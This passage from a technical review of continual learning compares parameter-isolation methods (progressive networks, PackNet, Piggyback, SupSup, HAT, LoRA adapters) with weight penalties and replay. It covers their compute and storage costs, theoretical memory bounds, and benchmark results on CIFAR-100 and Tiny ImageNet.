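The number of lateral connections grows with the square of the number of tasks. If every layer has d units, each lateral matrix has d² weights, as many as the column's own matrix for that layer. Column k needs k − 1 lateral matrices per layer, so n columns need 0 + 1 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2. Twelve tasks therefore require 66 lateral matrices per layer in addition to the columns' own 12, and 24 tasks require 276.

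In practice, Rusu and colleagues first compress the old columns' signals with a small extra layer, which they expect to keep the number of lateral weights close to the number of weights in the first column. In a fully connected network, however, the compressing layer takes input from every unit in every old column, so it keeps growing too. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (Kushawaha, Swikir and Abu-Dakka, 2026) replaces each lateral matrix with the product of two thin matrices of rank r. For layers of d units, this takes 2rd weights instead of d². The paper uses layers of 400 units, so a rank of 16, for example, would cut each lateral matrix from 160,000 weights to 12,800. The number of lateral matrices still grows quadratically.

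### Several tasks in one network

PackNet avoids growing the network by using the spare weights that most large networks have. After training on task 1, it sorts each layer's weights by absolute size and sets the smallest 50% or 75% to zero. This lowers accuracy, so PackNet retrains the remaining weights on task 1 for about half as many passes over the data as before, then freezes them. Training on task 2 changes only the zeroed weights, but the frozen ones stay active, so the second task can build on the first. PackNet then prunes task 2's own weights and repeats the process for the next task.

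If each round frees a fraction p of the weights that were available, p^k of the network remains free after k tasks.

| Share of weights still free | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 50% | 75% |
| After task 2 | 25% | 56% |
| After task 3 | 12.5% | 42% |
| After task 4 | 6.3% | 32% |
| After task 5 | 3.1% | 24% |

With p = 0.5, the first task keeps half the network and the fifth keeps 3%. With p = 0.75, they keep 25% and 8%. Five tasks would get equal shares only with pruning fractions of 80%, 75%, 67%, 50% and zero, in that order, and choosing those requires knowing the number of tasks in advance.

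Mallya and Lazebnik started from VGG-16, an image network already trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, with about 134 million weights in the layers concerned. They freed half of these for the first added task, then 75% of each added task's weights for the next one, so the three tasks had 67 million, 50 million and just under 38 million weights to train. Freezing the remaining weights prevented forgetting but reduced the network's plasticity, so later tasks did worse. The error rate on recognizing car models was 16.0% when cars were the first task added and 19.9% when they were the third. Some tasks need few weights, though. When cars came first, pruning 90% of the weights available to them left the task with 5% of the whole network and raised its error by only about two percentage points.

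PackNet also has to record which weights belong to which task. A weight assigned to task 3 is also used for every later task, so storing one task number per weight is enough. For four tasks, that number takes two bits, a sixteenth of the size of a 32-bit weight. The complete four-task network took 595 megabytes, compared with 2,173 for four separate networks. With 75% pruning throughout, its errors on birds, cars and flowers were 1.1 to 2.4 points higher than those of the separate networks. Its ImageNet error rose from 28.4% to 30.9% because of the first pruning, then stayed there. Under Learning without Forgetting, the ImageNet error rose to 39.2%.

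### Masks over weights that never change

*Piggyback* (Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik, 2018) permanently freezes the weights of a pretrained network and learns, for each new task, a mask that switches some of them off. For instance, if the weights are (0.4, −0.7, 0.2) and a task's mask is (1, 0, 1), that task uses (0.4, 0, 0.2).

Gradient-based training can't adjust a mask directly because the mask's entries jump between 0 and 1. Piggyback instead gives every weight a trainable score, initially 0.01, and switches the weight on when its score is at least 0.005. It computes the gradient for the mask entry and applies it to the score, ignoring the jump. After training, it discards the scores and keeps the mask, which takes one bit per weight, or about 3% of the network's size per task.

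Giving each task its own mask worked as well as training separate networks. With five tasks added to VGG-16, the error on cars was 11.9%, against 12.5% for a network trained only for cars and 54.7% when only a new final layer was trained on top of the unchanged network. The order of the tasks makes no difference because each mask is independent of the others. In the same comparison, PackNet's error on birds rose from 22.3% to 29.7% when birds were the fifth task added instead of the first.

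Piggyback depends on a well-trained starting network. *Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) removed that requirement. Its method, SupSup, starts with a large network of random weights, which are never trained, and finds a subnetwork for each task. This works because the network contains so many possible subnetworks that some of them perform well. SupSup can store the random seed that generates the weights instead of the weights themselves. On ImageNet divided into 100 tasks of ten classes, with the task given, SupSup reached 88.7% accuracy using 101 megabytes, while a hundred separate networks reached 92.6% using about 10,200 megabytes.

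Mask storage grows linearly with the number of tasks, and 32 one-bit masks take up as much memory as the 32-bit weights they cover. SupSup uses less memory by storing only the positions of the few active weights. Wortsman and colleagues also tried storing all the masks in a fixed-size associative memory, but demonstrated this only on the five tasks of Split MNIST.

Hard Attention to the Task (HAT) masks whole units instead of single weights, and it trains the weights as well. For each task, every unit i has a trainable number e_i and a gate

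a_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−s e_i)),

which multiplies the unit's output. The factor s grows during training and pushes each gate towards 0 or 1. HAT also remembers the highest gate value that any earlier task gave each unit. When it trains on a new task, it multiplies the gradient for the weight from unit j to unit i by

1 − min(a_i, a_j),

using those remembered values. If earlier tasks relied on both units, the factor is 0 and the weight is frozen. If they ignored either unit, the factor is 1 and the weight can change freely, since it had no effect on them. Values of 0.9 and 0.2 give a factor of 0.8, so protection is exact only once the gates have reached 0 or 1. A further term in the loss discourages each task from claiming new units, which saves room for later ones. The storage is small. Two layers of 1,000 units need 2,000 gates per task, while a mask over the weights between them would need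 a million entries.

### Low-rank adapters

For large language models, the usual way to give a task its own parameters is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes Wx + BAx. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Together they have 131,072 weights, about 0.8% of the 16,777,216 in W. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model's behaviour.

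*PEAM* (Guo, Gong et al., 2026) used this design for an agent that plays Minecraft, with separate adapters for crafting, gathering and combat on a model with 8 billion weights. The agent completed 69.7% of its long tasks, against 48.5% with one adapter shared by all three. The median call was also slightly faster, at 3.2 seconds against 3.5. But each version had only 33 trials, and the confidence intervals for the completion rates are 53% to 83% and 32% to 65%, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

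A system with separate adapters has to choose one for each input. O-LoRA avoids this by adding all their outputs, so the layer computes Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x and so on. Each new adapter could then worsen performance on earlier tasks. To limit this, O-LoRA freezes the earlier adapters and adds the sum of ‖A_i A_tᵀ‖² over all earlier tasks i to the loss as a penalty. The penalty is zero when the rows of the new matrix A_t are at right angles to the rows of every earlier A_i.

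If two rank-1 adapters have A₁ = (1, 0) and A₂ = (0, 1), an input of (1, 0) gives A₂x = 0, so the second adapter doesn't change the output for that input. An input of (0.8, 0.6) gives A₂x = 0.6, and the output changes. Real inputs from old tasks usually have some component in the new direction, so O-LoRA doesn't guarantee zero forgetting. It assumes that the old tasks' losses are sensitive mainly to changes along the directions their adapters already use. The number of adapters is also limited, because a 4,096-dimensional space has room for at most 256 rank-16 subspaces at right angles to one another.

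### Computation when the task is known

Plain training again takes six operations per weight for each example. The table gives operation counts as multiples of the count for the same step in a plain network. Replay with as many stored examples as new ones takes twice as many operations in training and the same number at inference.

| Method | Training step | Forward pass | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
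| Progressive network, dense laterals, twelfth task | 30 | 78 | 12 new matrices per layer |
| PackNet | 1, plus retraining after each task | 1 | 6% in total for four tasks |
| Piggyback | about 1 | about 1 | 3% per task |
| SupSup | about 1 | 1.01 | up to 3% per task |
| HAT | about 1 | about 1 | one gate per unit per task |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.67 | 1.01, or 1 if merged | 0.8% per task |

The figures for progressive networks are for a middle layer. To use the twelfth column, the system has to compute the other eleven, since their outputs feed into it. That takes 12 ordinary and 66 lateral matrix multiplications, or 78 in all. The backward pass takes less computation because it deals only with the new column, but a full training step still takes as much as replay by the second task and 3.3 times as much as plain training by the third. The common claim about computation is therefore right for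 this design.

This is wrong for the other methods. If replay has a relative complexity of 1, the mask methods have about 0.5 and a LoRA adapter has 0.34. The adapter needs less computation than plain training because the frozen matrix needs no weight gradients, which saves two of the six operations. A system that serves one task at a time can also merge BA into W before use, so that inference needs no extra computation. Masks also add little computation at inference. Wortsman and colleagues estimated that applying one takes about 1% of the time of a forward pass through ResNet-50, a standard image network.

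Of the methods that need less compute than replay, PackNet is the hardest to use in real time. Pruning and retraining make its total training about 1.5 times as long as plain fine-tuning, compared with twice as long for replay. But the extra work comes all at once at the end of each task, and it requires that task's data again. PackNet therefore suits a system that collects a batch of data and trains overnight better than one that sees each example only once.

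### Finding the right parameters

All these figures assume that the system is given the task identity. Without it, the system may use the wrong subnetwork, even though the old abilities are intact. Suppose a class-incremental system picks the right subnetwork for 90% of images, and that subnetwork classifies 95% of them correctly. Overall accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%, because a wrong subnetwork can't output the correct class. In domain-incremental learning, accuracy may fall less because a wrong subnetwork may still give the right answer.

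One way to choose a subnetwork is to run them all and use the most confident one's prediction. SupSup measures confidence by entropy, −Σ p log p over the predicted probabilities. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.06, while two of 0.5 have 0.69. A subnetwork's predictions usually have low entropy on the kind of data it was trained on. This method takes k forward passes for k tasks. PackNet can't combine them into one because each task uses a different set of weights, which changes the signals in every later layer.

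As a shortcut, SupSup blends all k masks into one, giving each a weight of 1/k, runs the input through the blended network and computes how increasing each mask's weight would change the entropy. It then picks the mask that would lower the entropy fastest. If a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes, the whole process is equivalent to about four forward passes, including the final one with the chosen mask, however many tasks there are. A more careful version discards half the masks at each step. For 100 tasks, it needs about seven steps, equivalent to about 20 forward passes.

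The shortcut still compares the gradient with each mask separately. In a convolutional network this adds little computation, because the comparison happens once per weight while the forward pass uses each weight at many positions in the image. In a fully connected network that classifies one image at a time, the comparison takes roughly as much arithmetic as trying every mask.

Wortsman and colleagues tested the single-gradient version on 2,500 shuffled-digit tasks. After 250 tasks, SupSup was 94.9% accurate without being told the task. They cite accuracies of 33.9% for online EWC and 29.3% for SI after ten such tasks. The test suits the method because one shuffled pattern looks nothing like another. When the tasks were digits rotated in steps of 10 degrees, SupSup needed the slower search and a batch of 128 images from the same task to identify it. They report that the approach has trouble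 with harder and less uniform problems, where a subnetwork can make confident predictions on data from a task other than its own.

Low confidence can also reveal a task boundary. In one experiment, SupSup received no task information, even during training. Every 100 batches, it checked whether any existing mask clearly matched the data, and if none did, it started a new one. It learned thousands of shuffled-digit tasks this way, so parameter isolation can work without being told when a new task starts, at least when the tasks are very different.

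Another approach trains a separate router to recognize the task. In *Is Parameter Isolation Better for Prompt-Based Continual Learning?*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) first run an image through a frozen pretrained model, and a small router predicts the task from the resulting features. A second run uses that task's settings, so inference takes two passes for any number of tasks. But the router can still forget, because it also has to learn tasks one after another. To prevent this, Li and colleagues use a small form of replay: they store a bell-curve summary of each old class's features and train the router on artificial features drawn from these summaries.

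An agent that can tell whether it has succeeded can try one set of parameters and switch if it fails. The Minecraft agent checks the result of each attempt, and if the chosen adapter fails, it passes the task to a larger and slower model. Kushawaha and colleagues have a language model choose among robot skills using a short description of each. When it was asked to open a drawer and had no skill for that, it tried the skills for opening a door and for reaching. Both failed, so the system trained a new column. These checks catch wrong choices, but a failed attempt by a robot takes far longer than a forward pass, and many systems get no feedback on whether their answer was right.

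### Does isolation block transfer?

Parameter isolation prevents backward transfer, since a task can't improve once its parameters are frozen. Forward transfer depends on the design. PackNet and progressive networks let each new task use everything learned before it, whereas a Piggyback mask uses the pretrained network but gains nothing from other tasks' masks.

Rusu and colleagues measured the benefit on variants of the video game Pong, expressing average scores during training as a percentage of a fresh network's. A progressive network with one earlier column reached 209%, compared with 181% for ordinary fine-tuning, which overwrites what the network learned on the earlier game. On Atari games with less in common, the same progressive setup reached 132% and fine-tuning 133%, while a progressive network with three earlier columns reached 141%. Keeping the old columns intact therefore didn't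 reduce forward transfer.

Access to old knowledge can also hurt performance. On the twelve simulated robot skills of Kushawaha and colleagues, separate networks with no connections between them succeeded 90.3% of the time, while a progressive network with dense lateral connections succeeded only 77.4% of the time. The dense version did worse overall because it failed completely on two skills, assembly and placing an object on a shelf. On the other ten, it averaged 92.9%, compared with 90.7% for the separate networks. The low-rank version, which also has a trainable gate on every lateral connection so that a new column can block unhelpful input from earlier ones, succeeded 97.8% of the time.

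Li and colleagues tested the objection more directly, using prompts, which are short sequences of trainable vectors that steer a frozen pretrained image model. Most prompt methods give each task its own fixed set. Li and colleagues instead built a shared pool of 15 prompts, and a router picks the best two for each image and blends them. Their method lowers the routing scores of heavily used prompts so that others are chosen more often. It also shrinks the gradients of heavily used prompts to a tenth of their size so that new tasks change them slowly.

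| Final accuracy, ten tasks, task not given | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Best method with isolated prompts | 94.5% | 77.2% |
| Best earlier method with shared prompts | 90.6% | 78.6% |
| Li and colleagues' shared pool | 95.0% | 79.0% |
| The same pool without the two rules | 88.6% | – |

The half-point lead over isolated prompts on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, is little more than the variation between runs. The lead of almost two points on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, paintings and other renditions, is more reliable. Sharing also made training on CIFAR-100 slightly faster, taking 2.66 hours compared with 2.85 for the best isolated method.

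The result most relevant to the objection is in the last row, where the shared pool without protection fell about six points behind the best isolated prompts. Sharing therefore helped only when combined with something like a penalty on changing important prompts. The method doesn't share all its parameters either, since each task keeps its own router and the system still has to predict the task to select the router. With protection, partial sharing beat strict isolation by a small margin, less than the gap by which it trailed without protection.

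*SPARS* applies a similar compromise to the weights of a whole network. After each task it scores every weight, using either the Fisher information or a variant that needs no labels, and freezes the several hundred thousand with the highest scores. It puts a penalty on their immediate neighbours in the same convolutional filter and lets all other weights train freely. All tasks share the frozen weights instead of each having its own region, and the sets chosen after different tasks overlap heavily.

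On ten tasks of 20 image classes each, with the task given, SPARS averaged 61.6% accuracy over the sequence, against 52.4% for the best isolation method and 82.1% for joint training on all the tasks. This lead over the isolation method is uncertain because the scores for the other methods come from earlier papers with their own training set-ups. SPARS also trains everything below the final layer at a learning rate of 0.00001, against 0.9 for the final layer, and such small steps limit forgetting by themselves. At the default setting, the penalty's gradient is about 0.001% as large as the ordinary gradient, and removing the penalty barely changes the average accuracy.

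In SPARS, the frozen and penalized weights together never exceeded 27% of the network over ten tasks. After ten tasks, PackNet would have 5.6% of its weights free with p = 0.75, and 0.1% with p = 0.5. But old tasks still use the remaining weights in SPARS, unlike PackNet's free weights. In the class-incremental version of the test, accuracy on old tasks fell by about 15 points from its peak.

That version also replaces the network's final layer with a statistical classifier, which stores the mean and covariance of each class's features. With the 512 features that this kind of network normally produces, each class's covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. For 200 classes, that makes 26 million numbers, more than twice the network's roughly 11 million weights.

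## What proofs say about learning without stored data

A learner that deletes its old examples still has to store something about them. Penalty methods keep an anchor, and isolation methods keep masks or adapters. Theorists have worked out how much a learner must store to avoid forgetting. They have also identified some abilities that a learner isn't guaranteed to keep if it stores only protected weights.

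### Perfect memory and NP-hardness

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, define a continual learner broadly. After each task it keeps its weights and can also store any other information, such as a buffer or Fisher scores. For the next task, it has only these and the new data. A yes-or-no criterion, such as an average error below 5%, determines which weights are acceptable for a task. An optimal learner must always end up with weights that are acceptable for every task so far.

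In the earlier two-weight model, task 1 has the loss (u + v − 2)², which is zero everywhere on the line u + v = 2. Training ends at one point on that line, u = 1, v = 1. If task 2 then requires u = 3, v must be −1 to keep task 1's loss at zero, and if it requires u = 0, v must be 2. If the next task isn't known in advance, the learner has to store the whole line. An EWC penalty anchored at (1, 1) with equal scores for u and v has circular contours around that point, so it doesn't represent the line.

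Under the perfect-memory theorem, an optimal learner must be able to reconstruct every parameter setting that the tasks so far allow, because a later task might allow only a setting the learner had lost. The theorem therefore assumes that the possible tasks are varied enough to single out any setting. If no possible task could tell several settings apart, the learner needs to be able to reconstruct only one of them.

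Perfect memory doesn't require keeping the data if the acceptable settings form a simple shape such as a line, which a few numbers can describe. Perfect memory becomes very demanding when those settings can form any shape, as they may in a neural network. Knoblauch and colleagues use the theorem to explain why replay is usually more reliable than penalties in experiments. They argue that stored examples approximately reconstruct the old tasks, while a penalty assumes a particular shape in advance. This explanation is plausible, but the theorem doesn't rank the two methods, and a small buffer of examples isn't perfect memory either.

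The other theorem by Knoblauch and colleagues concerns computation. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would also solve a large class of problems with no known fast method. They argue that a learner that can always find an acceptable setting can also decide whether two sets of settings overlap, which is NP-hard for some families of sets, including polytopes (shapes with flat sides). They add that even a linear model produces polytopes if the criterion is a limit on its prediction errors.

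The linear example is weaker than it looks, because each old example contributes two linear inequalities, and a learner that kept them all could find an acceptable setting by linear programming, which is fast even in the worst case. Any hardness must then come from how the learner stores the sets. The theorem also covers every kind of optimal learner, including one that uses replay, so it can't explain why penalty or isolation methods in particular would be too slow. Worst-case hardness is also a poor guide to practice here. *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng, 2022) notes that gradient descent works surprisingly well in deep learning despite theoretical predictions of intractability.

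### How memory grows with the number of tasks

Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound on memory. Their learner sees k tasks once each, in order, and must then label inputs from any of them with an error rate of at most ε. For some families of functions, it needs on the order of

k × d × b / ε bits.

Here b is the number of bits in one example, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Learning one task by itself takes roughly d/ε examples, or db/ε bits, so the bound is about as many bits as k separate learners would need. For ten tasks, d = 100, examples of 1,000 bits and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes, up to a constant factor.

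The proof treats the learner's memory as a message passed between three people. Alice has the first tasks, Bob has the last one, and Charlie has a single test input. Alice runs the learner on her tasks and sends its memory to Bob, who runs it on his task and sends the result to Charlie. If the learner works, Charlie can label the input, so the memory must be at least as large as the messages needed to solve this labelling problem.

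In a simplified version, each of Alice's k tasks contains d secret numbers, all labelled positive. Bob's task contains many other numbers from the same range as one of Alice's tasks, all labelled negative. Charlie gets either one of the secret numbers or one of Bob's and has to say which it is. Alice doesn't know which secret number will matter, so she has to send some information about all of them, which takes about kd bits. If she sends much less, Bob has to use about that many bits to describe his own numbers to Charlie.

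The bound includes storage for weights, buffers, anchors and adapters. In the worst case, therefore, every method needs more storage with each task, not just isolation methods. An anchor or buffer of fixed size must eventually fail on such a sequence of tasks.

However, the theorem allows the learner to draw any number of examples from each task and compute for any length of time. A large memory also doesn't have to make each step slow, since a system can store hundreds of adapters and train only one at a time.

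Learning takes much less memory if the whole sequence of tasks is repeated several times. With c passes, Chen and colleagues' algorithm needs about (k/ε)^(2/c) × db bits, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 tasks and an error rate of 1%, the number multiplying db is 10,000 in the one-pass bound, 100 with four passes and 10 with eight. They see this as encouraging for replay. But a replay buffer takes up memory, whereas each new pass in the theorem provides fresh examples that don't have to be stored. The result therefore applies more directly to a robot that keeps returning to the same places than to replay.

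### Classes that never appear together

In *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019) identify a problem specific to class-incremental learning. Suppose the first task is to tell white cats from black cats, and the second is to tell white dogs from black dogs. The model can solve each task by colour alone, so neither task trains it to tell cats from dogs.

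In this example, each image has two features. Colour is 1 for white and −1 for black, and animal is 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. The model computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. After the first task, the score for "white cat" equals the colour feature. The second task adds a score for "white dog", and the table shows two versions that training might produce.

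| Score | On a white dog | On a black dog | On a white cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| White cat: colour | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| White dog, version A: 2 × colour | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| White dog, version B: colour − animal | 2 | 0 | 0 |

On white dogs, both versions give a score higher than the white-cat score. Version A also does this on white cats, so the model would call every white cat a dog. The second task's data can't reveal this mistake because it contains no cats. Version A fits that data slightly better, because it gives black dogs a lower score. A faster processor wouldn't help, and neither would a penalty on the old weights, since both versions leave the white-cat score unchanged and the penalty is zero.

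Lesort and colleagues' proof generalizes this. To classify an old input correctly, the model must score its true class above every new class. Training can never check this comparison, because the scores for the new classes don't exist during the old task and the old inputs are no longer available during the new one. The model may still get it right by luck, as in version B, so the proof shows only that success can't be guaranteed. The same argument applies to isolation methods that have to work without the task identity, because a subnetwork trained only on cats has never learned to reject dogs.

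The proof assumes that the penalty protects only the old classes' scores, so it does not apply if the penalty also covers the new classes' scores. Suppose the model has a white-dog score from the start, with a weight of a for colour and b for animal, both initially zero. The old data can then supply a penalty for responding to cats. The score is a + b on a white cat and b − a on a black cat, so the penalty is (a + b)² + (b − a)² = 2a² + 2b². The model then trains on dogs with a squared-error loss, aiming for a score of 1 on white dogs and 0 on black ones. Training ends at a = ¼, b = −¼. The white-dog score is ½ on white dogs and 0 on white cats, the same as if the cats had been in the training data. The white-cat score, trained in the same way, is ½ on white cats, so the model classifies them correctly.

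Heckel (2021), in *Provable Continual Learning via Sketched Jacobian Approximations*, proves that a penalty with the full curvature of the old loss gives exactly the same result as training on all the data, for any model whose outputs are linear in its weights and which is trained with squared error. Heckel also tested a compressed version of this penalty on digits learned two at a time, without giving the task identity at test time. EWC failed completely, while the compressed penalty, which stored 100 vectors per task, did almost as well as training on everything. So penalties can separate classes that never appear together, but this one needs much more memory than EWC. After five tasks, it stores 501 numbers per weight, compared with two for EWC.

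### The price of storing curvature

As Li, Krishnan and colleagues (2021) note in *Lifelong Learning with Sketched Structural Regularization*, most penalty methods keep only the diagonal of the curvature matrix. In *Memory-Statistics Tradeoff in Continual Learning with Structural Regularization* (2026), Li, Wu and Braverman calculate what a learner gains by keeping more. They study two linear regression tasks with n examples each. Both tasks have the same correct weights but different mixes of inputs. The learner fits the first task, giving weights w₁, and then minimizes

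average squared error on task 2 + (w − w₁)ᵀ M (w − w₁),

where M is a matrix built from k stored vectors. The number k measures the memory spent on curvature.

Forgetting occurs here even though the tasks don't conflict. Suppose a feature is very common in task 1 but appears in only about one of task 2's n examples. Task 1 gives an accurate estimate of that feature's weight. Without a penalty, training on task 2 changes the weight to fit a single noisy example, and the resulting error doesn't shrink as n grows. Li, Wu and Braverman show that if k + 1 independent directions are equally important to task 1 and this rare in task 2, no penalty matrix built from k vectors can prevent this forgetting.

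In many datasets, a few directions matter much more than the rest. If the importance of the i-th direction is i^(−α) and the learner stores the top k, the bound is

expected excess risk ≲ expected excess risk of joint training × (1 + n / k^α).

Excess risk is the amount by which the error on both tasks exceeds the lowest possible error, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". With n = 10,000 and α = 2, the factor in brackets is 101 for ten vectors, 2 for a hundred and 1.01 for a thousand. If importance falls faster, with α = 4, ten vectors bring the factor down to 2. In a simulation with 200 weights and 5,000 examples per task, 15 vectors were enough to match joint training.

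The main theorem covers inputs with one active feature at a time and assumes that the important directions are the same in both tasks, though how much each one matters can differ. *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* analyses longer sequences of linear regression tasks and also finds that a well-chosen matrix penalty can match the error rate of training on all the data, while an equal penalty on every weight can't.

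A diagonal anchor works very well when the important directions line up with individual weights. It then needs only one number to protect each direction, and Li, Wu and Braverman's result implies that it can match joint training. But if the important directions are combinations of weights, scoring every weight may achieve little. In the two-weight model, the diagonal gives only a compromise, while the single vector (√2, √2), which also takes two numbers, reproduces the full matrix exactly.

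Storing more vectors also makes each training step slower. Applying the penalty takes about four operations per weight for every stored vector, two to measure how far the weights have moved along it and two to add its contribution to the gradient. Replaying 32 examples takes 192 operations per weight in a dense network, so a penalty with 48 vectors adds as much computation as replay. A penalty with 100 vectors adds about twice as much. In a network of 10 million weights, those 100 vectors also take up 4 gigabytes of memory. Crude penalties like EWC need little computation, but a penalty accurate enough to replace replay may lose that advantage.

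### Are replay and EWC the same constraint?

Wu (2026), in *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs*, argues that they are. EWC explicitly keeps the weights close to their old values, and replay does so implicitly, because the old examples raise the loss when the weights move too far. Wu describes both as minimizing the new task's loss while keeping

(θ − θ*)ᵀ F (θ − θ*) ≤ ε,

where F is the Fisher matrix and θ* the old weights. On this view, buffer size k and penalty strength λ are exchangeable, with k × λ roughly constant. A system that halved its buffer could compensate by doubling its penalty.

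Wu presents this rule as a heuristic and leaves testing it to future work. The derivation also doesn't support the rule. Wu estimates forgetting as T/k under replay and T/λ under EWC, with the same T in both. Setting these equal gives λ = k, so a larger buffer corresponds to a stronger penalty, but Wu's rule has λ falling as k rises. In a system that uses both methods, their effects would add up, so a constant sum of λ and k would make more sense than a constant product.

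Heckel's theorem shows only that, for linear models with squared error, replaying all the old data is equivalent to a full curvature penalty. In these models, a buffer of m examples produces a curvature matrix built from at most m vectors, so buffer size corresponds more closely to the number of vectors in Li, Wu and Braverman's bound than to λ. *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression* applies a similar idea by building a small memory whose curvature matches that of the old data, and reports much better accuracy than ordinary replay.

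In deep networks, the curvature of the loss changes as the weights move. Replay recalculates the old loss at the current weights, but a penalty uses the curvature measured at the end of the old training. Suppose a model with one weight has the old loss (θ² − 1)², which is zero at both 1 and −1, and training ended at θ = 1. The curvature there gives the penalty 4(θ − 1)². If the new loss is (θ + 1)², replay moves the weight to −1, where both losses are zero. With the penalty, the weight stops at 0.6, where the old loss is 0.41 and the new one is 2.56. No positive λ lets the weight reach −1, because the penalty doesn't account for the second solution and still pulls the weight towards 1.

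### Easier sequences of tasks

The hard cases in these proofs are often artificial, and simple penalties sometimes do far better than the theory suggests. On ten shuffled-digit tasks, Heckel found that EWC nearly matched training on all the data, although its diagonal approximated the curvature poorly. Even an equal penalty, with its strength tuned separately for each group of weights, came within 2%. Both did much worse on a smaller model, where a penalty with 400 vectors per task still came close to training on all the data. *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026) cites other studies in which an equal penalty performed about as well as one based on the Fisher information.

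More recently, researchers have tried to describe such cases by making assumptions about how the tasks are related. Peng, Tadipatri and colleagues (2026) do this in *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks* and report useful error bounds where earlier ones were too loose to be informative.

Other proofs assume that tasks arrive in random order. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* makes this assumption for linear regression tasks that can all be solved by a single set of weights. No method can guarantee that expected loss shrinks faster than 1/k, up to a constant factor, where k is the number of rounds of learning. For training without a penalty, earlier work had guaranteed only 1/k^(1/4). After 10,000 rounds, those rates give 0.0001 and 0.1, ignoring constants. An equal penalty on all the weights narrows or closes this gap, and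 so does limiting the number of training steps in each round. In this setting, a learner that can take only a few steps per task can have a better guarantee than one that trains on each task until its loss stops falling.

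## Accuracy against replay when computation is free

Most published comparisons pause the data until every method has finished training, so slow training doesn't lower a method's score. These comparisons measure accuracy separately from speed, but they can't show which methods would keep up with a live stream. If a weight-penalty or parameter-isolation method trails replay in such a test, the gap isn't due to computation time.

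### The same photographs in three settings

In *Three types of incremental learning*, Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) tested a dozen methods across the three settings, with nearly the same network and training schedule for each. Their harder benchmark, Split CIFAR-100, divides 100 classes of small colour photographs into ten tasks of ten. They pretrained the network's convolutional layers on similar photographs, then froze them. Each task lasted 5,000 steps of 256 images, and replay kept 100 images from each class. The table gives the final accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

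| Split CIFAR-100 | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 61.4% | 18.4% | 7.7% |
| EWC | 76.3% | 21.7% | 8.2% |
| SI | 74.8% | 22.6% | 8.1% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 78.6% | 29.5% | 25.6% |
| A separate small network for each task | 76.8% | – | – |
| Replay | 76.4% | 39.0% | 37.6% |
| Joint training on all tasks | 78.8% | 46.9% | 49.8% |

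When the task identity is given, EWC and replay each close 86% of the accuracy gap between no protection and joint training. EWC closes only 11% of the gap in the domain-incremental version and 1% in the class-incremental version, while replay closes 72% and 71%. The pattern was the same on Split MNIST, where EWC scored 99.1%, 63.0% and 20.6% in these three settings, respectively, and replay scored 99.0%, 93.8% and 88.8%.

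EWC's drop to 8.2% in the last column fits Lesort and colleagues' argument that training never compares classes from different tasks. But weight penalties can score higher, since Liu and Chang's repaired EWC did far better on a similar test with five tasks.

Replay uses less memory than EWC here, so memory size doesn't explain its lead either. At one byte per colour value, its 10,000 stored photographs take about 31 megabytes. The network has roughly 6.3 million trainable weights, so an EWC anchor takes about 50 megabytes. The buffer is still large relative to the dataset, since it holds a fifth of all the training images.

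The separate networks split the parameter budget, so each is much smaller than the network the other methods use. Van de Ven and colleagues argue that when the task is known, methods should be compared with these separate networks rather than with an unprotected network. Replay and EWC both score slightly lower than the separate networks. Learning without Forgetting scores about two points higher, so sharing one network brought a small benefit.

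Isolation appears in only one column because the system can't pick the right network without the task identity. One method in the study doesn't need the task identity. It trains a small generative model for each class and assigns an image to the class whose model fits it best. As in isolation, training on a new class doesn't change the older models. This generative classifier reached 46.8% in the class-incremental setting, nine points above replay and three below joint training, without storing any images. But it needs extra parameters for the generative models and has to compare all 100 classes for every image.

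### Rankings when the task is known

In *A continual learning survey*, De Lange and colleagues (2019) gave every method the task identity. Their main benchmark splits Tiny ImageNet into ten tasks of 20 classes each. They set the replay buffer at 4,500 images, about 6% of the training data, so that it took as much memory as a copy of their standard network.

De Lange and colleagues also chose each method's penalty strength using only the current task's data, as a deployed system would have to. Researchers often instead try many strengths and report the one with the best accuracy at the end of the whole sequence, which a deployed system can't do because it hasn't seen the later tasks. Tuning on the current task alone favoured MAS, which was less sensitive to the choice of strength than EWC or SI.

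| Tiny ImageNet, final accuracy | Small network (0.6 million weights) | Standard (3.5 million) | Wide (9.0 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 16.3% | 21.3% | 25.3% |
| EWC | 45.1% | 42.4% | 31.1% |
| MAS | 40.6% | 46.9% | 45.1% |
| PackNet | 46.7% | 49.1% | 47.6% |
| Plain replay | 39.6% | 37.3% | 39.3% |
| iCaRL | 43.2% | 47.3% | 44.2% |
| Joint training | 57.0% | 55.7% | 57.3% |

iCaRL is a more elaborate replay method. It also penalizes changes to the old outputs, and it classifies an image by finding the class whose stored examples have the most similar average features. PackNet beat it at all three network sizes. With the standard network and two other task orders, PackNet led by four points in one and trailed by a tenth of a point in the other.

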